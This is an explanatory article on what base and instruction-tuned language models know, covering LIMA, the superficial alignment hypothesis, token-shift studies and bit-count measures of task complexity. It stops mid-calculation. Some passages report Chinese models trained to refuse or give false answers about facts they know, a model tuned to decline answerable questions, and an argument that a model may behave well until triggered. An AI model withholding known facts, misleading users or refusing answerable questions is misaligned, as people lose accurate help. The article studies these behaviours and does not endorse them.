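# What base language models know and what their instruction-tuned versions can still tell you

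## What separates a base model from its instruction-tuned version, and what does it mean for either to know a fact?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To produce writing, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train in two phases. The first produces a base model, which continues text. The second turns that network into an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests and is the kind used in chatbots. The model learns nearly all its facts in the first phase. Researchers disagree about whether the second phase only brings those facts out, or also makes some of them harder to reach or even destroys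 them.

### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, developers run trillions of tokens of web pages and other documents through the network and adjust its weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Nobody labels facts or writes questions, but the network learns that Paris is the capital of France because this makes many sentences easier to predict. Pretraining takes most of the training time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports about 47 days of base training for the 32-billion-parameter version and about 9 days for everything afterwards.

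Post-training covers everything after pretraining and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the network on example requests paired with good responses. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the objective is still next-token prediction, but developers mask out the request so that the network learns to predict only the response. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, used about ten thousand examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

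In the next stage, preference training, people or other models compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers first train a reward model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. Supervised fine-tuning corrects the model one token at a time, whereas RLHF grades the whole response and also teaches the model what to avoid. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the compared pairs.

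The most recent addition is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a maths problem or a piece of code, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This reward does not directly protect the model's knowledge of, say, rock bands. Lambert estimates that this stage took about 5% of total compute for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the method popular. Its share has grown a lot since.

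Base training and post-training are not always clearly separate. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data late in Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for post-training, so a "base model" may already have seen many questions paired with answers. For some instruction-tuned models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, no comparison is possible because the developer never released the base version.

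### Three ways to put the same question

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that the band Oasis played its first gig at a club called the Boardwalk. Someone can prompt a model for that fact in at least three ways.

- **Through a chat template.** The template is fixed markup that separates the speakers. The model receives a marker that opens the user's turn, then "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", then a marker that closes the turn and another that opens the assistant's. Whatever the model writes next is the reply.
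- **As a plain question.** The model receives the same seven words and no markup.
- **As a completion prompt.** The model receives "Oasis played their first gig at" and carries on from there.

Post-training uses the first form throughout, so a tuned model has been trained on it a huge number of times. The third form resembles the ordinary prose that base models are pretrained on.

In Lambert's example, a base model receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. This is a reasonable guess about the document, because on a quiz sheet or an exam paper another question very often follows the first, and nothing in the prompt rules out a quiz sheet. The continuation is therefore almost no evidence of whether the network has stored the fact that Paris is the capital.

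How often this happens depends on the model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 maths questions and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base tried to answer least often, and they call it nearly a pure base model. The Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer every time. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had mixed question-and-answer text into the pretraining data, which would mean these models were already partly tuned before instruction tuning.

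One drawback of completion prompts is that a base model keeps writing after it has given the answer. Lambert shows Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gives George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a note on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, also gives Bush, but adds only his dates in office and finishes in two sentences.

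A few-shot prompt fixes much of this by showing solved examples first. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) followed the rule "Never ask a question" for base models. To get the areas of lakes and other places, they wrote one line stating the area of Lake Victoria, another stating that of the Bodensee (Lake Constance), and a third about Lake Vygozero that stopped just before the number. The model can infer from this pattern what to supply and how long the answer should be.

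### Four situations for one fact

A model might fail to name the Boardwalk for several quite different reasons, and accuracy on a question-answering test doesn't distinguish between them.

| Situation | Given an article on Oasis, cut off just before the venue | Asked where Oasis first played |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never encoded | Names some other plausible club | Names some other plausible club |
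| Encoded but not recalled | Names the Boardwalk | Names some other club |
| Recalled but not stated | Names the Boardwalk | Declines or misleads, though the Boardwalk comes up on another attempt or in another format |
| Stated | Names the Boardwalk | Names the Boardwalk |

The middle column follows the test that Calderon and colleagues built. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the source text up to the point where the answer appears. In one version the model simply continues. In the other, a direct question replaces the last sentence, because tuned models sometimes wander when asked to continue a document. They sampled eight responses, had another model grade them, and computed

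g = correct / (correct + incorrect).

A fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one of these two tasks. It counts as known only if g is above 0.5 on all four questions in a separate set, which ask for the fact in both directions ("Where did Oasis first play?" and "Which band first played at the Boardwalk?"), with two phrasings for each.

By this measure, missing facts are mostly a problem in small models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the one-billion-parameter model encoded 15% of the facts and the 27-billion-parameter model encoded 77%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98%. The facts all came from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in pretraining, so models would probably encode a smaller share of more obscure facts.

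The same frontier models recalled far fewer facts than they had encoded. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts directly, and 11–12% even when they could write out intermediate reasoning first. The test is strict, since a model that can say where Oasis first played but can't name the band when given the club fails on that fact. Still, the failures look like trouble accessing encoded facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly as large a share of facts from rarely visited pages (94.5%) as from popular ones (99.5%), but it directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

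Facts that a model can recall but doesn't state are harder to identify, because a withheld answer and a missing one may look the same from outside. The best evidence comes from models whose developers trained them to withhold facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models on topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The Qwen3 models usually refused or gave false answers, but they occasionally answered correctly, which they could hardly have done without knowing the facts. They stated more of the facts when given a text to continue without the chat template.

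Caution can have a similar effect. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models draw on retrieved documents as well as their own memory, includes models that developers fine-tuned to say "I don't know" more readily. The paper reports that one three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. On the questions it attempted, the model was about as accurate as before (52.2% against 50.3%), and much of the fall came from declining questions that other models got right. This is consistent with the model withholding answers it could have given, but doesn't prove it, because other models' success doesn't show what this one could have recalled, and some of the answers were in the documents. An over-cautious model like this might well decline the Oasis question even if it could recall the Boardwalk.

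Users see only one of the four, the stated fact, and even a correct statement can mislead them about what the model knows. A model that names the Boardwalk once in ten attempts may be guessing among famous clubs.

### Recall and recognition

Recall means producing the Boardwalk in answer to an open question, while recognition means picking it from a list of four clubs. Recognition is easier, partly because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and partly because the list includes the name, so the model doesn't have to produce it unprompted.

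Calderon and colleagues found that models had learned the link between a name and a fact in both directions, but had trouble producing the name. On open questions, GPT-5 did better when asked for the fact in the order of the source text (82.9%) than in reverse (74%), and nearly all the other models showed the same weakness. Earlier researchers had read this "reversal curse" as a sign that a model learns the link in one direction only. But when the questions came with options, the reverse direction was no harder, and for nine of the thirteen models it was easier.

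Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, go further and define knowledge through ranking. Take a question q, every correct answer a and every plausible wrong answer ã, and choose some method S of scoring answers with the model. Knowledge of the fact, for that question, is then the share of pairs in which the correct answer wins:

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of all pairs).

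S, the score used to rank candidate answers, might be the probability that the model writes the answer, or the output of a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity and predicts whether the answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues compared the two on about 1,700 questions and three models, and the classifier showed more knowledge every time, by a relative average of 40%. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the true answer in 1,000 attempts. Whether the model "knows" such a fact depends on which S you care about, and for someone typing questions into a chatbot, the model doesn't know it.

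All three of those models were instruction-tuned, as were the frontier models in the Calderon study. Without comparing a tuned model to its base model, we can't tell whether a gap between what it stores and what it outputs came from tuning or was already there after pretraining.

### What a score belongs to

A model's score on a test depends on the prompt, the rule for sampling answers and the grader, as well as on the model's weights. Changing any of these can change the score substantially.

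The prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same five maths benchmarks with three prompts. It averaged 38.2% with the bare question, 26.5% with Qwen's own template, and 0.0% with the template DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. This is an extreme case, but *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) also found that adding the chat template, with the rest of the prompt held fixed, lowered maths accuracy on all six models tested. These are maths results, so the size of the effect may not carry over to factual recall.

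Khalil and Mourad drew 8 to 12 answers per question wording from the base version of Gemma 3 27B, on 100 questions about areas. The most frequent answer was right for 88% of the questions, and the right answer appeared at least once for 95%. The first figure is more useful to someone who needs a single answer, while the second is closer to a measure of what the model can produce at all. A tester can also skip sampling and check whether the model gives the correct option a higher probability than the others. Lambert notes that this method is common for base models, which have not been tuned to answer questions, while testers usually have tuned models write out an answer. Unless a comparison of base and tuned models accounts for this, a difference in their scores may come from the difference in method.

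Whether an answer counts as correct also depends on the grading rules. Khalil and Mourad's task accepted any area within 5% of the reference, so 66,000 square kilometres would be correct for Lake Victoria. If a model places the first Oasis gig at "a club in Manchester", a strict string match would mark it wrong, while Calderon and colleagues' grader could label the answer partly correct and leave it out of the calculation. A grader that accepts only the club's name may fail a base model that gives the right name and then rambles.

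### The puzzle

Some researchers hold that tuning adds almost nothing to what a model knows and takes little away. The best-known version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which claims that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining, while later training mainly teaches format and style. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is consistent with this view. The base model and the RLHF version did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, which test recognition. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of how traits are distributed in populations, is also consistent with it. All the models did poorly, but in every family the tuned version matched or beat its base model.

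The other line of research measures how much accuracy models lose after tuning. Khalil and Mourad gave the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B the same kind of completion prompt, to rule out the chat format as the cause of any difference. The base model answered 88% of the area questions correctly, and the tuned model 58%. They call this kind of drop the instruction tax. The same two models showed no loss on the population study's test of knowledge.

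## Does fine-tuning only bring out what pretraining taught?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* and gave it its usual wording. They wrote that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (here, post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can already write like a forum troll, an encyclopedia or a patient expert, and on this view post-training mostly gets it to stick to the expert. They inferred that if alignment is largely about style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a base model.

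It is easy to read three different claims into this:

- Tuning adds no facts. Anything the tuned model knows, its base model knew already.
- Tuning removes no facts. Anything the base model could recall, the tuned model still can.
- Tuning is cheap. A few examples turn a base model into a good assistant.

According to the hypothesis, tuning adds almost no facts, and according to its corollary, tuning needs relatively few examples. Neither implies that the model keeps the facts it learned in pretraining. It is natural to assume that it does, because a model that only learns a new format has no obvious reason to forget where Oasis first played.

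### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues started from the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with responses, without RLHF. They picked 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote another 200 themselves, and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

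They then gave 300 new prompts to the resulting model, also called LIMA, and to five others, and asked crowd workers which response was better. The workers preferred LIMA's response to that of GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, or saw no significant difference, in 43% of cases. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. LIMA also usually beat the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

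Two smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not make its responses more helpful, as rated by ChatGPT. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to LIMA's training data, the share of excellent replies in live chats rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations can hardly teach a network to converse from scratch, so it must have learned most of that ability in pretraining.

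None of this measured factual accuracy. The crowd workers chose the response they liked better, and nobody scored the responses against a list of correct answers or asked the base model the same questions. In one of the paper's sample chats, LIMA contradicts a fact it had stated correctly earlier. It first mentions Neil Armstrong's famous first step on the Moon. A few turns later, when the user asks for an eyewitness version, it has Buzz Aldrin step out first, with Armstrong following. The user had asked for fiction, but the story is about a real event.

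The preference scores are also weaker than the headline 43% suggests. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this figure combines wins and ties. The workers preferred LIMA in 18% of cases and GPT-4 in 57%, and the post estimates that LIMA would win 29% of the time without the ties. It also objects that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks. A commenter defended them, arguing that benchmark questions often leak into training data and that GPT-4 was a very demanding comparison.

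The post then argues that the corollary is probably false. A thousand good responses fit a character who is always honest, but they fit a character who behaves well only until something triggers bad behavior equally well, so a small dataset can't rule out harmful answers. RLHF might, because it does more than train the model to predict text. Another commenter objected that the hypothesis doesn't claim that a small dataset can rule anything out, which seems right. The post's argument is about how reliably a model behaves and has little to do with where its knowledge came from. The disagreement is hard to settle because Zhou and colleagues said a small dataset could tune a model "sufficiently" without saying what counts as sufficient, a gap that *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) later tried to fill.

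### More examples, higher scores

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, supplied some of the missing benchmarks. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA dataset and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8k, a set of school maths problems. On new problems from the same set, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. But when they asked GPT-4o to compare the responses using LIMA's own judging prompt, it chose the less accurate LIMA copy on 84.4% of the problems and the maths copy on 0.24%. On questions that require combining two facts, though, the more accurate copy also won more of the comparisons.

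They also tested how scores change as the training set grows, on maths, coding, instruction following and two-step questions, with up to 10,000 examples. The scores followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to the results. Under this formula, doubling the examples multiplies the score by the same factor, 2^(1/b), whether you start from 500 or 5,000. It has to break down eventually, since no score can pass 100%, but Raghavendra and colleagues found no plateau like the one in LIMA's helpfulness ratings.

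To see what the extra examples were teaching, they had GPT-4o sort the mistakes made by the base model and by copies tuned on 100, 1,000 or all of the available examples. Formatting mistakes had mostly stopped falling by 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict, while reasoning mistakes kept falling. They also report that total mistakes correlate more strongly with reasoning mistakes than with formatting mistakes (r² of 0.98 against 0.93 in maths). That difference means very little with only four versions to compare, and the continued fall in reasoning mistakes is better evidence.

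So tuning for maths takes more examples than tuning for chat, but that doesn't mean the model learned anything new. A base model may already be able to do the arithmetic unreliably, and may need thousands of examples to do it reliably. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between raising the probability of behaviours the model can already reach and expanding the set it can reach. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either, so you can't tell which happened from the training method alone.

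*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, agrees that post-training mostly extracts abilities already in the base model, but argues that the gains are too big to call "superficial". Its example is OLMoE, an open model whose average score on a set of evaluations rose from 35 to 48 after its developers improved the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged.

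### Where the two models' predictions differ

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base and tuned models token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They gave a tuned model a prompt and had it write a response by always choosing the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the response so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. They called the position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

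For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions across 1,000 prompts were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The shifted share was similarly low between two other models and their base versions: Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, whose developers used supervised fine-tuning without RLHF. The models' predictions differed most near the start of a response, and the shifted tokens were mostly words like "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "Remember", which set the tone or introduce a refusal. In one response about dogs, the answer "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were nearly all at unshifted positions.

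Results are similar for more recent models. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the method on models trained for reasoning and found that after supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted. Reinforcement learning shifted fewer positions.

This is good evidence that tuning adds few facts. If Llama 2 had learned a Chihuahua's weight during post-training, its base model probably wouldn't rank the right digits first. Experiments with prompts also support this. Lin and colleagues got assistant-like answers from base models with a fixed prompt and no tuning. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that prompted base models could produce responses very similar to those of their tuned versions.

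It is much weaker evidence that tuning removes nothing, because the method only compares the models on text that the tuned model wrote. If the tuned model never mentions a fact, there is no position at which to check whether the base model would have. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the models were asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name. The base version of Mistral 7B, given their prompt, correctly named Meta, while Mistral-7B-Instruct replied, "No, Facebook did not change its name." The error could be entirely in the first word, because once a response begins "No, Facebook did not", even a base model that knows about Meta would probably continue with "change its name". A token count would then show the two models agreeing almost perfectly, even though the tuned model got the fact wrong.

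A small share of shifted tokens can also have a large effect. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths. One version's predictions were almost identical to the base model's at more than 98% of positions. As the base model wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition, the team swapped in the trained model's choice at some of the positions where the two disagreed. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per response, raised accuracy from about 8% to about 25%, matching the trained model. Swapping about 29 base-model tokens into each of the trained model's responses lowered its accuracy to about 8%.

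Where the two models diverged, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time. So reinforcement learning mostly selected among continuations that the base model already ranked highly, which fits the idea that post-training brings out existing abilities. But you could have learned almost nothing about the tripling in accuracy from the number of tokens that changed.

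### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of post-training is restyling. A language model's layers turn the text so far, x, into a list of numbers f(x), and a final matrix W converts these into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze all of the base model's layers and trained only an adjustment to that last matrix, ΔW, so that the scores

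(W + ΔW) f(x)

matched the tuned model's predictions as closely as possible. The adjusted model can re-weight its choice of words but can't change how it processes the text. They call whatever it gains this way superficial knowledge.

| Model | Maths problems correct | TruthfulQA: true and informative | Harmful requests answered with maximum harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
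| Base with adjusted output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| Base with adjusted output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

On these Llama 2 models, restyling recovered all of the safety behaviour, 58% of the improvement in maths and 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. On Mistral 7B, it recovered almost all of the safety behaviour but only about a quarter of the improvement in maths.

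In one of their examples, restyling doesn't correct an arithmetic error. A customer buys three batches of pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The adjusted model lays out the problem as neatly as the tuned model does, but gets a total of $894 instead of the correct $694, which the tuned model gives. For the first digit of the total, the base model's top choice was 8 and the tuned model's was 6, so the answer depended on a single shifted token that has nothing to do with style.

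The TruthfulQA gap is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues tested only 100 questions, so the 7B models differ by two answers and the 13B models by sixteen. A model can also do badly on this test by repeating a myth that it has the facts to reject, so the remaining gap doesn't show that post-training taught the 13B model new facts. Chen and colleagues also trained the adjustment on questions from the same four datasets they tested it on, which probably makes restyling look more effective than it would be on unfamiliar questions.

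There is a deeper problem with treating a change to the earlier layers as a sign of new knowledge. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions on judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, and whether a statement, sometimes a negated one, is true. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity and compared their verdicts with the models' own answers. On negated statements, the classifiers separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models still answered badly, and post-training repaired their answers. On authorship, the classifiers again did well, but post-training made the models' answers worse on average.

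Laubrock combined layers from the base and tuned versions and traced the change in authorship judgements to the early layers and the repair on negation to the middle ones. Both sets of layers are well before the output layer, so Chen and colleagues' method would count them as deep. But most of what changed was how the network turned information it already had into an answer. The direction of that change depended on the training data. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved authorship judgements on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it made the model tend to call the human messages AI and the AI messages human.

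### Adding facts, losing facts and cheap tuning

Fine-tuning can add facts if the training data contains them. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote two questions about each. One asked for the fact directly, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father (Billy Ray Cyrus). They then used the events to fine-tune both the base model and a copy that they had already tuned on older two-step questions. The direct questions were part of the training data, so the two-step questions are the fairer test. The base model's score on these rose from 12% to 37%, and the copy's from 27% to 55%.

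Before that training, the base model got 8% of the direct questions right and the copy got 32%. The copy's tuning data contained nothing from after the cutoff, so the gain can't have come from new facts. The copy presumably drew on things the base model could already have recalled or guessed, such as who was a famous singer in 2023. The same experiment therefore shows that tuning can bring out old knowledge and, with different data, add new knowledge.

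So "tuning adds no facts" is at best true of ordinary instruction tuning. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning a poor way to teach new knowledge, because models need extensive evidence to learn a fact reliably and this stage of training is comparatively small. But the size of the dataset doesn't show whether a model learned anything new. Raghavendra and colleagues needed only 100 events to teach new knowledge, while Interconnects puts the industry norm for instruction tuning at roughly a million prompts, a thousand times LIMA's dataset, and still describes the result as bringing out what the model learned in pretraining.

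Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues found that instruction tuning did not add knowledge or skills, and that it degraded a model's knowledge when they trained all of its weights. When they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, the model learned little beyond how to open a response and which style words to use.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also make a model worse. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on LIMA's thousand examples, and its maths accuracy fell from 22.4% to 1.4%. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, which took the last number in each response as the answer, since a model that writes more may well end on a different number. On TruthfulQA, which they scored differently, the same model fell from 33% to 28%, while both Llama 2 models improved after the same training.

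*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tested factual accuracy more directly. It reports that after a small Qwen model was trained on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, its accuracy on a separate set of factual questions fell 7.4 percentage points from its peak. Training only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, cut the fall to 0.9 points. This version followed instructions slightly less well than the fully trained one but still better than the base model, so the model could learn to act as an assistant without most of the loss.

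## Can that claim be made precise enough to test?

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis with a common unit, the number of bits of extra information a pretrained model needs to score well on a task. If a few thousand bits are enough, nearly everything else the task requires must already have been in the weights.

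### The shortest program that reaches a score

They define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, how often each input comes up, and a rule for scoring answers. In school maths, an input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", where "five" scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is

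C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ },

which is the length in bits of the shortest program P that scores at least δ. If δ is 90%, that program has to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it is presumably enormous. Now give the program a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

Here P_θ is a program that can use the model. It may be very short, because it might only have to load the model and show it what kind of answer to give. The difference between the two lengths,

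I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

is the amount of information the model contains about doing the task that well.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are very complex on their own but need only a short program once you have a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff for how short the program must be or how high it must score, so they plot the two against each other. No single result can therefore refute the general hypothesis, but you can test a version with specific numbers, such as "this model can reach 70% on school maths with under 5,000 bits".

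Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, because they generalise Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, which no algorithm can compute for every string. Finding a program that reaches the score gives an upper bound, but a shorter program may exist. For C(T_δ), which allows no pretrained model, even a reasonable upper bound is hard to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore estimate only C(T_δ | θ), and I(T_δ; θ) remains unmeasured.

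### Three ways to write a short program

They built programs in three ways, each based on an existing argument that tuning is superficial: that it needs few examples, that it changes few weights, or that a good prompt can replace it. They counted the script and any data it carries as part of the program, but treated Python and its libraries as part of the machine.

In the first method, the program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and answers the test questions. To save space, it stores the examples in a code based on the model's predictions. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain the principle with a sender and a receiver who have identical copies of a model. An outcome to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with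 probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Examples that the model finds predictable therefore add very little to the program's length.

In the second method, the program contains an adapter, the small set of extra weights that LoRA trains, stored at 16 bits per weight. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried a variant that learns how many extra weights to keep and how precisely to store them. In the third method, the program contains a compressed prompt with a few solved examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. This method doesn't change any of the model's weights.

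Each method gives only an upper bound on the bits needed, because better examples, coarser rounding or a better prompt might reach the same score with fewer. The bounds from adapters are probably very loose. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorise random tokens and found that the adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, far below the 16 bits each weight adds to the program.

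A much smaller adapter can also be enough. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, or 208 bits, and raised the already instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on the GSM8K maths problems. The paper also cites an earlier result of 88.2% for the same model without extra training, so much of the gain may have come from presenting answers in the form the grader expected.

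### How many bits the models needed

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They use "pretrained" to mean the checkpoint at the end of the first training stage. For Olmo 3, this checkpoint comes before the training stage that added instruction data to the released base model.

Without adaptation, these checkpoints solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A program of about 1.2 million bits, or 150 kilobytes, raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.63 to 34.43.

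Prompts mostly gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest. The script for the prompt method takes up 3,704 bits by itself. If the 4,358-bit program used this method, only 654 bits were left for the prompt.

So little information can raise a score by more than 40 points because, Donoway and colleagues suggest, one example can rule out many wrong ideas about what the task is. "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and a single solved example shows which kind the user wants, which is all the information a model needs if it can already do the sum.

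The best scores required much longer programs. Olmo3-7B reached its maximum on GSM8K, 67.6%, with about 5 million bits, and its maximum on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions such as "do not use commas", with about 25 million. These scores depended on pretraining, since nothing Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried got above 1.1% on GSM8K when they started from a randomly initialised network of the same design.

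They then repeated the measurements on the post-trained versions. Increasing program size beyond about 10,000 bits made very little difference, because the models already did well with almost no help. They concluded that post-training "collapses the complexity" of reaching a high score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the developers of both model families included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, which could partly explain the collapse. To separate out this effect, they also ran the comparison on translation and a test of logical inference, but their headline figures come from GSM8K and IFEval. The post-trained models had also gone through the later stages of base training, which the "pretrained" checkpoints had not, so some of the difference may not come from post-training.

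You would also expect a shorter program after post-training whether it had brought out an old ability or taught a new one, because in both cases the weights now hold information that the program used to carry. The lengths measured before post-training are more informative because they put an upper bound on how much information the model needed to be given, but only for scores that the pretrained model could reach. SmolLM3 never got past 58.4% on GSM8K before post-training, even with programs of several gigabytes, and scored 82.8% afterwards, so there is no upper bound for the last 24 points.

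### Replies to the critics

Raghavendra and colleagues, like Lambert, had objected that a few examples don't bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes the target score. A model can need very little information to reach 72% and a great deal to reach 90%, and both are points on the same curve. This removes the contradiction, but partly by giving up the claim that a thousand examples are as good as a million, which is still wrong under the new definition.

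Their answer to Chen and colleagues, who counted only changes to the output layer as superficial, is more convincing. When they trained just that layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, the resulting program was longer and less accurate than others they had found. They also see no reason to count a change as superficial only if it is in the last layer. This fits Laubrock's finding that changes in earlier layers can alter how a network uses information it already has.

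They also criticise a result that seems to support their side. BitDelta, a compression method, can shrink the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight, and its inventors took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, that would still be 3 billion bits, while the whole maths training set compresses to about 30 million. Sending someone the data and letting them redo the training would therefore take about a hundredth as many bits as sending the compressed difference.

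The same reasoning applies to their report that SmolLM3 needs a program of about 50 billion bits to reach its best GSM8K score before post-training. That is roughly the size of the entire model at 16 bits per weight, so the program apparently just contains a complete fine-tuned copy. A program that contained the training data and repeated the same training should score as well and be less than a thousandth as long.

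### Counting the bits in a fact

All of these tasks mainly test skills. A short description of long multiplication is enough to work out any product, but no rule will give you the venue of Oasis's first gig. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses the founding year of an institution as an example. You might narrow it down to about 500 plausible years, but picking the right one still takes about 9 bits of information that you can't work out from anything else you know.

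Li also found evidence of this difference in real models. On reasoning tests, newer models generally match older ones many times their size. But when Li tested 100 open models on obscure facts, newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size.

This makes it possible to work out roughly how many facts a short program could add. The following arithmetic is an illustration and doesn't come from any of these papers. Suppose a quiz asks N unrelated questions, and for each one the model considers 1,024 answers equally likely. Each correct answer then costs log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. There are 2^(10N) possible answer sheets for the quiz, but only 2^4,358 different programs of 4,358 bits, and each program produces one sheet. A program of that length can be sure of supplying the correct sheet only if

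10N ≤ 4,358,

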